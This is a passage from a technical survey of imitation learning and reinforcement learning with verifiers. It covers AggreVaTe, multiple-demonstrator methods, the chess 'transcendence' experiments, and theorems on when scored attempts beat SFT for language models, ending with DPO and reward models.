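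The guarantee covers only the best policy in the sequence, and later policies can be worse than earlier ones. Cheng and Boots give a two-step control problem in which a policy is a single number, used as the action at both steps, and the best number is 0. Starting from 1, AggreVaTe moves to 10, then 55, then 220, because the first action strongly affects the second situation and each update fits the policy to situations that the new policy no longer reaches. They show that adding a penalty to the training objective can make the sequence converge.

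AggreVaTe also uses the demonstrator's time less efficiently than DAgger, because each attempt yields only one value, while a 100-step DAgger attempt can yield 100 labels. Ross and Bagnell suggest using DAgger to get a reasonable policy and then AggreVaTe to refine it.

A demonstrator's values can also mislead a weaker learner. Suppose a driver can take a short road between two cliffs or a longer, safe one. The demonstrator would score 10 on the short road and 8 on the safe one. The learner would also score 8 on the safe road, but would average only 5 on the short one because it falls off half the time. AggreVaTe still steers the learner to the short road, because it uses values based on what the demonstrator would achieve. Ross and Bagnell also propose starting the learner in situations typical of the demonstrator and letting it finish the attempt. The values then reflect what the learner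 can achieve, but this is reinforcement learning on the learner's own results, and it works well only if the starting situations resemble those that a good policy would reach.

### Results above the demonstrator

*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) adapted AggreVaTe to neural networks trained by gradient descent and tested it on four simulated control tasks. The demonstrators were imperfect networks trained by reinforcement learning.

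| Task | Source of the values | Learner's reward compared with the demonstrator's |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | Demonstrator's own value network | 25% higher |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | Demonstrator's own value network | 5.8% higher |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | Demonstrator finishing the attempt | 5.4% higher |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Demonstrator finishing the attempt | 3% lower |

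These figures are averages over five or ten runs, using the best policy found so far in each run. The theoretical guarantee applies to that policy, but reporting it somewhat overstates the method's performance. Still, three of the four learners beat the demonstrator itself, which is a stronger result than beating an imitation of it.

A fifth test shows the difference between the two claims. The task was to work out the structure of handwritten algebra. The demonstrator used the correct answers, so nothing could beat it. AggreVaTeD attached 92.4% of symbols correctly. A network of the same type scored 81.3% after imitation alone and 82.6% after imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. Each figure has a spread of about 10 points, so the ranking is only suggestive.

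Values also greatly reduce search. On Acrobot with short attempts, a policy with random initial weights almost never earns a reward, and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms often failed to improve. Sun and colleagues prove that this reduction can be exponential. In the earlier example of 20 successive two-way choices, reinforcement learning may have to explore a large share of the paths. If the demonstrator is optimal and reports exact values, the learner can rule out half of the remaining paths with one comparison at each choice.

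### Looking further ahead

Outside simulations, learners usually have to estimate the demonstrator's values from limited data. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) proved in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* that small errors in these estimates can make the learned policy much worse. If every estimate differs by ε from the value of the best possible policy, one-step improvement can fall short of that policy by an amount of order εγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

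Their example is an endless task with two rows of states. Each step has a cost of 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, and the learner can move to either row at any time. With the best play, the cost still to come is 0 from the top row and 1 from the bottom row. If the learner's estimates of these costs are slightly above 0.5 for the top row and slightly below 0.5 for the bottom row, each is wrong by only about 0.5. But they rank the rows in the wrong order, so the learner moves to the bottom row every time. With γ = 0.99, its total discounted cost is 99, compared with 0 for the best policy.

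No real demonstrator could have these values. If one did, the improved policy's loss would be no higher than the demonstrator's, which is about 0.5. The example therefore shows the harm from wrong value estimates, not from an imperfect demonstrator whose values the learner knows exactly.

The remedy is for the learner to look k steps ahead, choosing its behaviour to maximize the rewards on those steps plus the demonstrator's estimated value at the end of them. In the earlier example, a two-step search from situation A finds the 10 points at B if one good action at B is enough to earn them. In general, the shortfall is at most of order εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ε drops from 99 for one step to about 9.5 for ten steps and 1.5 for fifty.

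A longer look-ahead, k, makes learning harder because the learner must search over more combinations of actions and its estimates become noisier. If k covers the whole task, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, and the demonstrator's values serve at most as hints. The best k therefore depends on how good the estimates are.

Sun, Bagnell and Boots tested this by estimating values from a fixed batch of demonstrations, without further access to the demonstrator. On tasks with continuous actions, where the estimates were poor, a learner that looked only one step ahead learned very little. Good performance required looking ahead about 20% to 30% of the task. Looking further ahead also worked much better than a single step on Acrobot. AggreVaTeD had done well there with one step, but it had used the demonstrator's own value network.

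### Several demonstrators

When a learner has several demonstrators, the one with the highest average reward may not be the best to imitate in every situation. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) gives an example with a short series of choices between left and right. One demonstrator always goes left and the other always goes right, and each earns 1/2. Switching between them once earns 3/4, and switching twice earns the maximum of 1.

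The MAMBA method scores each situation s by V_max(s), the value of whichever demonstrator would do best from there. The ideal policy then picks the action with the highest expected total of immediate reward plus V_max of the next situation. This policy is at least as good as every demonstrator in every situation. Suppose demonstrator k is the best in situation s. If the learner takes k's action, the best demonstrator in the next situation is at least as good as k, so the expected total is at least V_max(s). The ideal policy's action has at least as high a total as k's. The performance difference lemma also holds with V_max in place of V, and again every term is zero or positive.

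A simpler rule is to follow whichever demonstrator has the highest value in the current situation. This cannot do worse than the best demonstrator either, but if one demonstrator is best everywhere, the rule only reproduces it. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) gives an algorithm for learning such a policy one step at a time. At each step, the algorithm estimates the demonstrators' values in the situations that the partly learned policy reaches. In the paper's experiments, the learned policy never did worse than the demonstrators and in several cases did much better.

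MAMBA also has a setting, λ, that blends look-aheads of different lengths. At λ = 0 it makes one-step improvements, and at λ = 1 it is full reinforcement learning. On CartPole with a single imperfect demonstrator, λ = 0 produced a policy that was much better than the demonstrator but not optimal. Of the tested settings, λ = 0.9 did best and λ = 0.5 did worst, so performance did not rise steadily with λ.

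Cheng and colleagues used partly trained networks as demonstrators, some of them very weak. On CartPole, the best scored 87 and the worst 9. Adding demonstrators that were strictly weaker than the first still helped the learner, although the benefit shrank on more complex robots. With more demonstrators, the learner must estimate more value functions from the same amount of practice. The researchers attribute MAMBA's gains over its demonstrators to its use of reward information, which cloning and DAgger ignore.

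*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that demonstrators in this setting are usually black boxes, so the learner can watch what they do but does not know their value functions.

### Voting among demonstrators

A learner can surpass its demonstrators without value estimates if they make different mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is named for cases where a model trained only to imitate a group performs better than every member of it.

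They first prove that plain imitation cannot achieve this if every demonstrator is equally likely to answer each question. With unlimited data, the model's probabilities become the average of the demonstrators' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

Changing how the model picks its answers can get around this result. Language models have a setting called temperature, usually written τ. The standard form raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 0.1 to about 98% and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives its most probable answer almost every time. For a model that has averaged many demonstrators, this amounts to taking a vote among them.

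Suppose five demonstrators answer five questions, and each gets a different question wrong. Every demonstrator scores 80%. A model that imitates the group perfectly also scores 80% on average at temperature 1, because it answers each question wrong one time in five. At a temperature near zero it scores 100%, because it gives the most common answer, and on each question four of the five demonstrators are right.

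Now suppose all five demonstrators make the same mistake on the same question. Each still scores 80%, and so does the vote. The right answer to that question never appears in the data, so no temperature can recover it. If four demonstrators share the mistake and the fifth gets everything right, the vote does worse than the best demonstrator, scoring 80% against 100%.

A model can surpass a single demonstrator if the demonstrator's mistakes are random. Zhang and colleagues consider a demonstrator that usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks an answer at random. The random picks are spread over all the options, so the best answer remains the most probable, and sampling from the model at a low temperature removes the noise.

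### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on chess games from Lichess. One model's training data included only games between players rated up to 1000, and the limits for the other two were 1300 and 1500. Each model learned to continue the text record of a game without being given the board position or the players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each model's own rating by playing it 300 times against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

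At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Both models were rated well above every player they had imitated. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its demonstrators.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the voting explanation, because weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and different players make theirs at different moments.

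Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' moves vary less. They argue that a player rated 1000 is roughly a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. Moves did vary less in the datasets with higher rating caps, in positions common enough to measure. But this compares only three datasets, and the two successful models both stopped near 1500. The third model may have failed because a small model that plays without being shown the board has trouble getting much further.

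The chess models surpassed the demonstrators in their training data, but not the best available ones. The researchers deliberately excluded games by the many Lichess players rated above 1500. Zhang and colleagues also say the experiment gives no evidence that models can find solutions beyond human experts, because the voting effect only removes errors.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

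An imitator can exceed the people it imitates in other ways besides voting. Cunningham (2023) asked whether human performance is a ceiling for such models in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to exceed it. Skill denoising is the voting effect. Skill selection means answering each question as the demonstrators who know the subject would. Skill generalization means combining what different demonstrators know to answer a question that none of them could.

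They tested all three with a network of facts about fictional people and places, which could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They then trained a language model on paragraphs about the network written by simulated experts, each of whom knew part of it.

For denoising, each expert knew a random share of the facts and replaced the rest with random errors. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but close to 20% at temperature 1. Voting works even though most experts are wrong, because about 20 of the 100 give the same right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones. If the wrong experts had all made the same mistake, that mistake would have won the vote by four to one.

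Selection can work even when people share misconceptions, provided that experts write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each scores 70%. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates this text perfectly is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time on both subjects. The model beats both experts without a lower sampling temperature. The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer each question. Under that assumption, the model would score 70%, the same as each expert.

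Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing the facts into 5,000 areas and having each expert know only 1% or 10% of the whole. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to the areas they knew.

Generalization was much harder. The questions required combining two facts that no single expert knew together. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book, and another where that author was born. After training on 80,000 examples that each linked facts known to one expert, the model answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple method based on which names tend to appear together. Describing the single facts in more varied wording raised the model's accuracy to 37%.

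Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised accuracy to over 60%. Once the model has named the author, it only needs to look up one more fact that some expert knew, so the problem becomes one of selection. The researchers note that their three categories do not include discovering a skill absent from the data. A model trained this way can combine facts that nobody had combined before, but each fact still comes from a demonstrator.

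### What values and votes require

The demonstrator's most common action may not be its most valuable one. Suppose the demonstrator in situation A picks the 5-point action 60% of the time and the 8-point action 40% of the time, for an average of 6.2. An imitator sampled at low temperature always takes the more common action and earns 5, less than the demonstrator. A learner that has the demonstrator's action values takes the 8-point action instead. Lowering the temperature helps only where the most common choice is also a good one, and imitation data alone is not enough to tell whether it is.

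To provide values, a demonstrator must be able to judge actions it would not take. A trained game-playing network often estimates these values already, but a written solution to a mathematics problem contains only the steps its author took. A developer could have a teacher model finish a partial solution 20 times and count how often it succeeds, but a program or person would have to check the answers, and that checker is a verifier. Asking the teacher to estimate its own chance of success avoids the checking, but any errors in its estimates can then mislead the learner.

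Voting works only if the demonstrators' errors are diverse and largely independent, or if the demonstrators mostly keep to what they know. A large number of demonstrators is not enough, because models trained on similar text, or on outputs from the same teacher, probably share many mistakes. Voting over many answers from one teacher removes its occasional slips but not the errors it makes every time. If a developer has one strong teacher with consistent errors and no access to its values, neither method can correct those errors.

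## Theorems comparing demonstrations with verified attempts

A verifier can correct errors that a demonstrator makes every time, because its scores need not depend on what the demonstrator would have done. A developer with a limited budget must choose between paying for demonstrations and paying for scores on the model's own attempts. Recent theorems show that scored attempts are the better choice if the starting model already succeeds reasonably often and its successes vary in quality. If the model almost never succeeds, the scores provide almost no information.

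### Equal numbers of demonstrations and scores

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train the same base model. An imitation learner gets n correct solutions from a demonstrator, without scores. A verifier-based learner gets n of the base model's attempts, each with a score, and never sees the demonstrator's solutions. Both then solve new problems with a limit of H tokens per attempt.

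The reward is higher when the model reaches the correct solution sooner. Each token earns 0 until then, and each later token earns 1 whatever the model writes. With H = 1,000, an attempt that succeeds after 200 tokens earns about 800 points, one that succeeds after 800 tokens earns about 200, and one that never succeeds earns nothing. A lower average reward can therefore mean slower solutions, fewer solutions, or both.

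The demonstrator in the theorem is the best policy within a fixed distance κ of the base model. Setlur and colleagues measure distance by the χ² divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi_e,\pi_b)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_b(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_e(y\mid x)}{\pi_b(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]\;\le\;\kappa$$

Here π_e is the demonstrator and π_b the base model. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, and the demonstrator always solves it by drawing from the base model's correct solutions in their usual proportions, the divergence on that problem is 1/p − 1. This is 1 when p = 0.5 and 999 when p = 0.001.

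So the theorem covers demonstrators that resemble the base model at its best, but not a far stronger teacher that reliably solves problems the base model almost never solves. Setlur and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that models fine-tuned on text very unlike their own may just memorize it. But developers often have a much stronger teacher, and the theorem does not establish whether they should imitate that teacher or use reinforcement learning from a verifier.

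### Heterogeneity and anti-concentration

The result depends on two properties of the base model. One is heterogeneity, which measures how much each token choice changes the expected reward, summed over the whole attempt. For the demonstrator's own choices, this sum equals the variance of its total reward, σ².

Suppose one demonstrator earns 500 points on every attempt, and another earns 800 on half its attempts and 200 on the other half. Both average 500, but σ is 0 for the first and 300 for the second. To match the second, a copy must reproduce its mix of fast and slow solutions. In 100 demonstrations, the share of slow solutions typically differs from the true share by about 5 percentage points, which moves the copy's average up or down by 30 points. With 10,000 demonstrations, the error is about 3 points. The error shrinks as σ/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and Setlur and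 colleagues prove that in the worst case no method that uses only demonstrations can avoid a loss of this order.

Anti-concentration means that the base model has a reasonable chance of doing clearly better than its own average. The theorem sets a bar at σ_b√κ points above the base model's mean on a problem, where σ_b is the standard deviation of its reward. No policy within distance κ can average more than this, so any attempt that clears the bar is at least as good as the demonstrator's average. The share of attempts that clear it is c. For κ = 0.25, the bar is half a standard deviation above the mean:

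| Base model's reward on a problem | Mean | Standard deviation | Bar | Share above the bar (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 or 200, equally often | 500 | 300 | 650 | 50% |
| 900 once in 100 attempts, otherwise 0 | 9 | 90 | 54 | 1% |

The bottom row also shows that the demonstrator in the theorem can be weak. It averages at most 54 points on this problem, which means it solves the problem in about 6% of attempts. Anti-concentration is a demanding form of coverage because it counts only attempts that beat the model's average by a certain margin.

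### The rates and the gap between them

Setlur and colleagues analyse a simple verifier-based method:

1. The base model attempts n problems, and an annotator scores each attempt.
2. The learner keeps every candidate verifier that fits these scores closely.
3. It then chooses the policy that does best according to the least favourable of the remaining verifiers.

The caution in step 3 guards against overoptimization because a policy cannot gain by exploiting a flaw in just one verifier. A verifier with a large average error is unlikely to fit all n scores, so the average error of the verifiers that do fit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the final policy concentrates on the best attempts, where a verifier's error can be up to about 1/c times its average.

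If σ grows in proportion to H, the shortfalls relative to the demonstrator are:

$$\text{imitation: at least of order } \frac{H}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{scored attempts: at most of order } \frac{H\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{c\,n}$$

Here |ℛ| is the number of candidate verifiers and δ is the allowed probability of failure. If we ignore the logarithm and constant factors and set H = n = 1,000 and c = 0.25, imitation loses about 32 points and the verifier-based method loses about 4. If H and n both rise to 10,000, imitation loses 100 points and the verifier-based method still loses 4. The gap therefore grows as √H when data grows in proportion to the token limit.

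But the maximum reward also grows with H, and imitation's loss falls from 3.2% to 1% of that maximum, so longer attempts do not make imitation worse in relative terms. The comparison also depends on c. With c = 0.01, scored attempts are guaranteed to lose at most 100 points at either size, which is no better than the figure for imitation.

The logarithm can also be very large. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that it grows with the number of parameters in the verifier, by up to 32 bits for each 32-bit parameter. For a verifier with a billion parameters, the bound is far too loose to predict an actual loss, so the theorem is best read as a claim about how losses scale.

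### Faster rates from demonstrations alone

The √n rate applies because the demonstrator is imperfect. Its solutions are all correct, but some are slower and so earn less reward. Joshi and colleagues show that a learner with only demonstrations can do much better if the demonstrator always earns the highest possible reward.

They assume that the learner knows a limited set ℛ of possible reward functions, one of which is the true one, but they allow the demonstrator to choose among correct answers in any way it likes. For rewards between 0 and 1, their method has a shortfall of order

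$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}\;+\;\frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}$$

where Δ is how far the demonstrator falls below the best possible reward. With log|ℛ| = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 0.001 for an optimal demonstrator and 0.011 for one with Δ = 0.1.

If the reward were 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a demonstrator that is always correct would be optimal, and the √n term would vanish. Much of the gap that Setlur and colleagues found therefore comes from rewarding speed. Even so, Joshi and colleagues prove that ordinary SFT, which maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations, can fail in their setting because it trains the model to reproduce how the demonstrator chooses among perhaps millions of correct answers when any one would do.

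The slow rate for imperfect demonstrators is a real limit, not just a weakness of the proof. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, illustrate this with a question that has two possible answers, which the demonstrator answers correctly slightly more than half the time. If the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, a learner needs on the order of a thousand demonstrations to tell which answer is correct, but could find out from a single verifier score.

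Chakraborty and Ma also prove that the slow term disappears if the learner may return two answers and receive credit for the better one. In the example, it would return both. But a user who needs a single answer still has to choose between them, which requires a verifier or some other judge.

### Tests on language models

Setlur and colleagues first tested their theorem on an artificial task with the small language model GPT2-xl. Each problem consisted of five numbers. A hidden code matched each number to a token, and a response was correct if it contained the five matching tokens in a row. For imitation, they sampled from the base model until they had one correct response per problem. For reinforcement learning, they trained a verifier on scored attempts and optimized the model against it.

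As the token limit rose, the SFT model fell further behind the demonstrator, while the reinforcement learning model stayed close to it up to much higher limits. Beyond those limits, the reinforcement learning model also fell behind, probably because the verifier became less accurate on long responses. With a less heterogeneous base model, SFT did better than reinforcement learning. The SFT demonstrations were also filtered for correctness, so the test compares two ways of using a verifier.

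The tests on larger models compared SFT with best-of-N rather than with reinforcement learning, which needed too much compute at these lengths. Best-of-N used a verifier trained on the base model's scored attempts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the researchers used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each SFT example joined a random number of wrong solutions to a correct one, to teach the model to keep revising. Best-of-N used test-time tokens about eight times as efficiently as SFT, and training data about six times as efficiently.

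They also tested s1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from Google's Gemini. Sampling several short responses and using a verifier to pick one worked better than making s1 reason for the same total number of tokens. Gemini may not have been close to s1's base model, so the theorem does not cover this result, which is better evidence about how to spend computation at test time than about how to train.

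The Llama results do support the role of heterogeneity. SFT did better on the least heterogeneous problems and best-of-N on the most heterogeneous. In the anti-concentration measurements, which used κ = 0.5, about a quarter of correct solutions met the threshold. That makes c about 5% on a problem that the model solves 20% of the time. On a problem that it solves 1% of the time, c is about 0.25%, and the guarantee is 20 times weaker.

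### Demonstrations that never turn back

More data shrinks both losses in the theorem of Setlur and colleagues. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) describes a problem that more data cannot fix, because the demonstrations leave out a skill the model needs.

They model reasoning as a search through a graph. One edge leads from the start to a fork with W branches. Each branch passes through K "diamonds", which are pairs of points with L parallel edges between them, and ends at a leaf. One leaf is the target. A wrong branch resembles a line of argument that turns out to lead nowhere, so the solver has to go back and try another.

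The model chooses each edge based only on the last edge it crossed and its direction of travel, with no information about the target. After pretraining, it is equally likely to choose any edge at its current point, including the one it just crossed.

Wei and Kim then fine-tune this model on shortest paths from the start to a leaf. These paths only go forward, and the SFT loss changes the model's choices only in situations that appear in the data. The model therefore learns to keep going when it is moving forward, but still chooses at random when it is moving backward.

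With L = 4, a model going back through a diamond first reaches a point where four of the five edges lead backward, then a second where only one does. It gets through with probability 4/5 × 1/5 = 0.16. If it turns around at either point, it continues all the way to the leaf, as it was trained to do, and has to start going back again.

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, which include wrong branches. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a small penalty for each step. The verifier ends an attempt at the target, so a model moving backward has often just left a wrong leaf. Continuing toward the fork then usually shortens the attempt. The update favours whichever choice leads to the target in fewer steps on average.

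Early in training, the signal can favor the wrong move in the middle of a branch, since the model may have turned around before reaching the leaf. This happens less often as the model's forward moves become reliable. Wei and Kim prove that the model eventually learns to keep going in the same direction, forward or backward, at every point between the fork and a leaf. The length penalty is essential because, without it or a limit on steps, every attempt would eventually reach the target and earn the same reward.

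For W = 3, K = 5 and L = 4, each branch is 11 steps long, and the model enters two wrong branches on average before it finds the right one. The expected search times are:

| Model | Steps to reach the target |
|---|---|
| After pretraining only | about 940 |
| After SFT on shortest paths | about 82,000 |
| After reinforcement learning | about 56 |

The reinforcement learning model spends 22 steps on each wrong branch, 11 in and 11 out. The SFT model needs about 40,900 steps to get out of one. Training on perfect demonstrations made it almost 90 times slower than the pretrained model, which does not head straight back to the leaf after every wrong turn.

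In general, the search time is of order WK after reinforcement learning and at least of order W × L^K after SFT. In Wei and Kim's calculation, each extra diamond multiplies the SFT time by about (L + 1)²/L, which is 6.25 in this example, rather than by L, which is 4.

The gap is large in large part because the model has no memory. If a separate program stops the model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction, the time after SFT falls to order WKL, only a factor of L above reinforcement learning. A real language model can reread its earlier steps, so it is probably closer to this case than to the exponential one.

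Wei and Kim's last theorem matters most for the choice between the two methods. It shows that the pretrained model, when fine-tuned on traces from the model trained by reinforcement learning, including its wrong branches and backward moves, also finds the target in order WK steps. In a simulation, they added correct backward moves to the shortest-path data for a random share of the situations, and search times fell as the share rose.

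SFT therefore failed because of what the demonstrations showed, not because it relies on imitation. Once a model that can backtrack exists, it is the best available demonstrator, and a model trained to imitate it can match it without a verifier. The first backtracking traces still have to come from reinforcement learning or from people writing out false starts and corrections by hand.

### When no attempt succeeds

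Wei and Kim's pretrained model always reaches the target eventually, so its attempts always contain something to learn from. A limit on the length of attempts can remove that guarantee. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that SFT followed by reinforcement learning can then fail to teach a small model anything.

They model the problem as a line of positions from 0 to K, where an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it reaches K within L steps. The student can move only one position at a time, and at first it goes left or right with equal probability. The demonstrator always jumps at least two positions, much as a large model might skip steps that a small one has to write out.

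SFT fails because the student assigns probability zero to each of the demonstrator's jumps and cannot change that. Reinforcement learning then starts from a random walk, which reaches K within L steps with probability at most 2exp(−K²/2L). So with up to exp(K²/4L) attempts, the student receives no reward with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−K²/4L).

If K = 1,000 and L = 10,000, the student would almost certainly fail in all of 72 billion attempts. It is likely to reach K only if L is on the order of K², which here is a million steps.

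The same demonstrations are far more useful as starting points. Zhang, Huang and colleagues start the student from the demonstrator's last position before the goal and let it practise until it succeeds. They then start it one jump earlier, and so on back to 0, joining each new piece to the route already found. If the demonstrator makes 500 jumps of two positions, the student has 20 steps to cover each jump, and a random walk does so at least 64% of the time. With ten attempts per jump, or 5,000 in total, the student has at least a 97% chance of completing the route within the limit of 10,000 steps.

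This version only memorizes a route, so it doesn't show that the student would do well on new problems. The practical version, also called BREAD, gives the student the opening of a teacher's solution when all its own attempts fail, and adjusts the length of the opening until some attempts succeed and others fail. The researchers compared it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that compares the score of each attempt at a problem with the average score of several attempts.

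They found signs of both of the lemma's conditions in real models. In GRPO training, a small model failed all eight attempts on nearly half the problems in a batch. SFT on 1,000 hard problems with solutions by much stronger models lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 49.4% to 42.6% or 40.8%, depending on the teacher.

On 500 problems that a 3-billion-parameter model had failed in all three attempts, GRPO, SFT and the two combined achieved little, while BREAD improved steadily. On MATH as a whole, however, the same model reached 84.6% with SFT followed by GRPO, 84.3% with BREAD and 68.1% with GRPO alone. The lemma therefore seems to describe the hardest problems in a dataset rather than typical ones.

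### The relative budget

Many tasks lie between near-certain failure and near-certain success. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, build on the theorem of Setlur and colleagues to describe this range with one number:

$$\xi\;=\;\frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

H is again the token limit, and T is the number of tokens the base model writes before it first reaches a correct solution. If T averages 4,000 and H is 2,000, the model's relative budget ξ is 0.5.

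When ξ is far below 1, only unusually quick solutions fit within the limit, and the share c above the bar shrinks with the chance of finding one. How fast it shrinks depends on the problem. Wachi and colleagues model T as the total time needed to find a number of separate insights, one after another, which leads to a gamma distribution. The chance of solving a problem within the limit is then:

| Relative budget ξ | One insight needed | Five insights needed |
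|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 63% | 56% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.9% |

A tight limit is much more harmful when a solution has several parts. Wachi and colleagues also bound the number of attempts that guarantees progress in one round of training. When ξ is small, this number scales as the chance of success to the power −3/2, so a 1% chance multiplies it by about 1,000.

When ξ is far above 1, learning is reliable but slow, because almost every attempt already earns close to the maximum. At ξ = 10, the gain per round is about a tenth of the gain at ξ = 1, and learning needs at least ten times as many attempts. Reward signals are therefore most informative when ξ is around 1. Successful solutions also vary most in length there, since some finish quickly by luck and others barely fit within the limit. By the lower bound of Setlur and colleagues, imitation can lose the most performance in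 this range.

Wachi and colleagues measured these quantities for three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school mathematics problems, the signal was negligible below ξ = 0.8. The share above the bar peaked near 1.2, and the variance of the reward levelled off between 1.5 and 1.8. They also trained two of the models with GRPO under different token limits. Accuracy rose sharply as ξ approached 1 and improved little beyond 1.5.

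Part of that rise may have a simpler cause. If the short limits also applied during testing, they would have cut off many answers the model could otherwise have finished. The experiments also did not include SFT, so they do not test the prediction that imitation is weakest near ξ = 1.

In this theory, imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. A model that needs 20,000 tokens on average has a relative budget ξ of 0.2 under a 4,000-token limit. If SFT on a teacher's solutions cuts the average to 4,000, ξ rises to 1 and reinforcement learning becomes practical.

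A pilot experiment by Sagtani and Garg is consistent with doing SFT first. On their hard problems, 15 steps of GRPO raised the base model's score only from 0.311 to 0.314, while SFT on 1,200 demonstrations raised it to 0.785. But 15 steps is a very short run, and the base model already succeeded often enough to earn some reward. In the full study, reinforcement learning added little after SFT, so doing SFT first does not guarantee further gains.

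### What each theorem assumes

All the theorems about scored attempts assume that the scores are accurate, even where the learner has to train its own verifier on them. They differ more in what they require of the demonstrator and the base model:

| Theorem | Demonstrator | Base model | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues: √H gap | Always correct, varies in speed, statistically close to the base model | Rewards vary widely, and a fixed share of attempts clears the bar | Accurate scores on n attempts, with more reward for early success |
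| Joshi and colleagues: fast rate without scores | Earns the highest possible reward | No condition | None, but the true reward belongs to a known, limited set |
| Wei and Kim: backtracking | Shows only shortest paths | Knows the graph, has no memory, can reach every leaf | Recognizes the target and penalizes length |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues: SFT and reinforcement learning both fail | Takes steps that the student cannot represent | Almost never succeeds within the limit | Recognizes success within L steps |
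| Wachi and colleagues: relative budget | Not used in training | Solves each problem in a finite average time | Accurate, with more reward for early success |

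## Controlled experiments on whether judging is easier to learn than producing

The scores in the theorems above give the learner information that the demonstrations lack. In much of the preference training of language models, the verifier is a reward model that developers fit to people's choices between responses, so it adds no information beyond those choices. Developers then train a policy against the reward model with reinforcement learning, although it would be simpler to fit the policy directly to the same choices. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigate why using a reward model and reinforcement learning usually produces better models. They favour the explanation that judging is easier to learn than producing on many tasks, a difference called the generation-verification gap.

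### The data-processing objection

In theory, the longer route should have no advantage. Let θ stand for what the human judges want, D for their recorded choices, and r̂ for the reward model fitted to D. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, gives:

$$I(\theta;\hat r)\;\le\;I(\theta;D)$$

Here I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity contains about another. The reward model r̂ is computed from D, so it can't contain more information about the judges' wishes than D does, and it may contain less. Reinforcement learning adds no human judgement beyond what is in D, however many attempts it uses, because the policy writes the attempts and r̂ scores them. The starting model has other knowledge, but both routes begin with that model.

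This objection applies only to a verifier learned from a fixed dataset. A program that runs code against tests provides new information with every attempt, and so does a person who judges new responses.

### Why both routes should reach the same policy

The best-known direct method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the best policy under the penalized objective, which is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives, up to a constant for each prompt:

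$$r_\pi(x,y)\;=\;\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Every policy π therefore also defines a reward model, which scores a response highly if π makes it more probable than the starting model π_ref does. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes reach the same optimum if the reward models and policies form matching classes, meaning that each reward function the separate reward model can represent corresponds to a policy, and vice versa. The proof has three steps:

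1. Both routes fit the same choices with the same loss, over the same set of reward functions. They therefore find the same best function, r̂ = β log(π̂/π_ref), where π̂ is the policy that DPO finds.
2. Reinforcement learning against r̂ multiplies π_ref by exp(r̂/β), which equals π̂/π_ref. The product is π̂.
3. The probabilities in π̂ already add up to one, so rescaling changes nothing.

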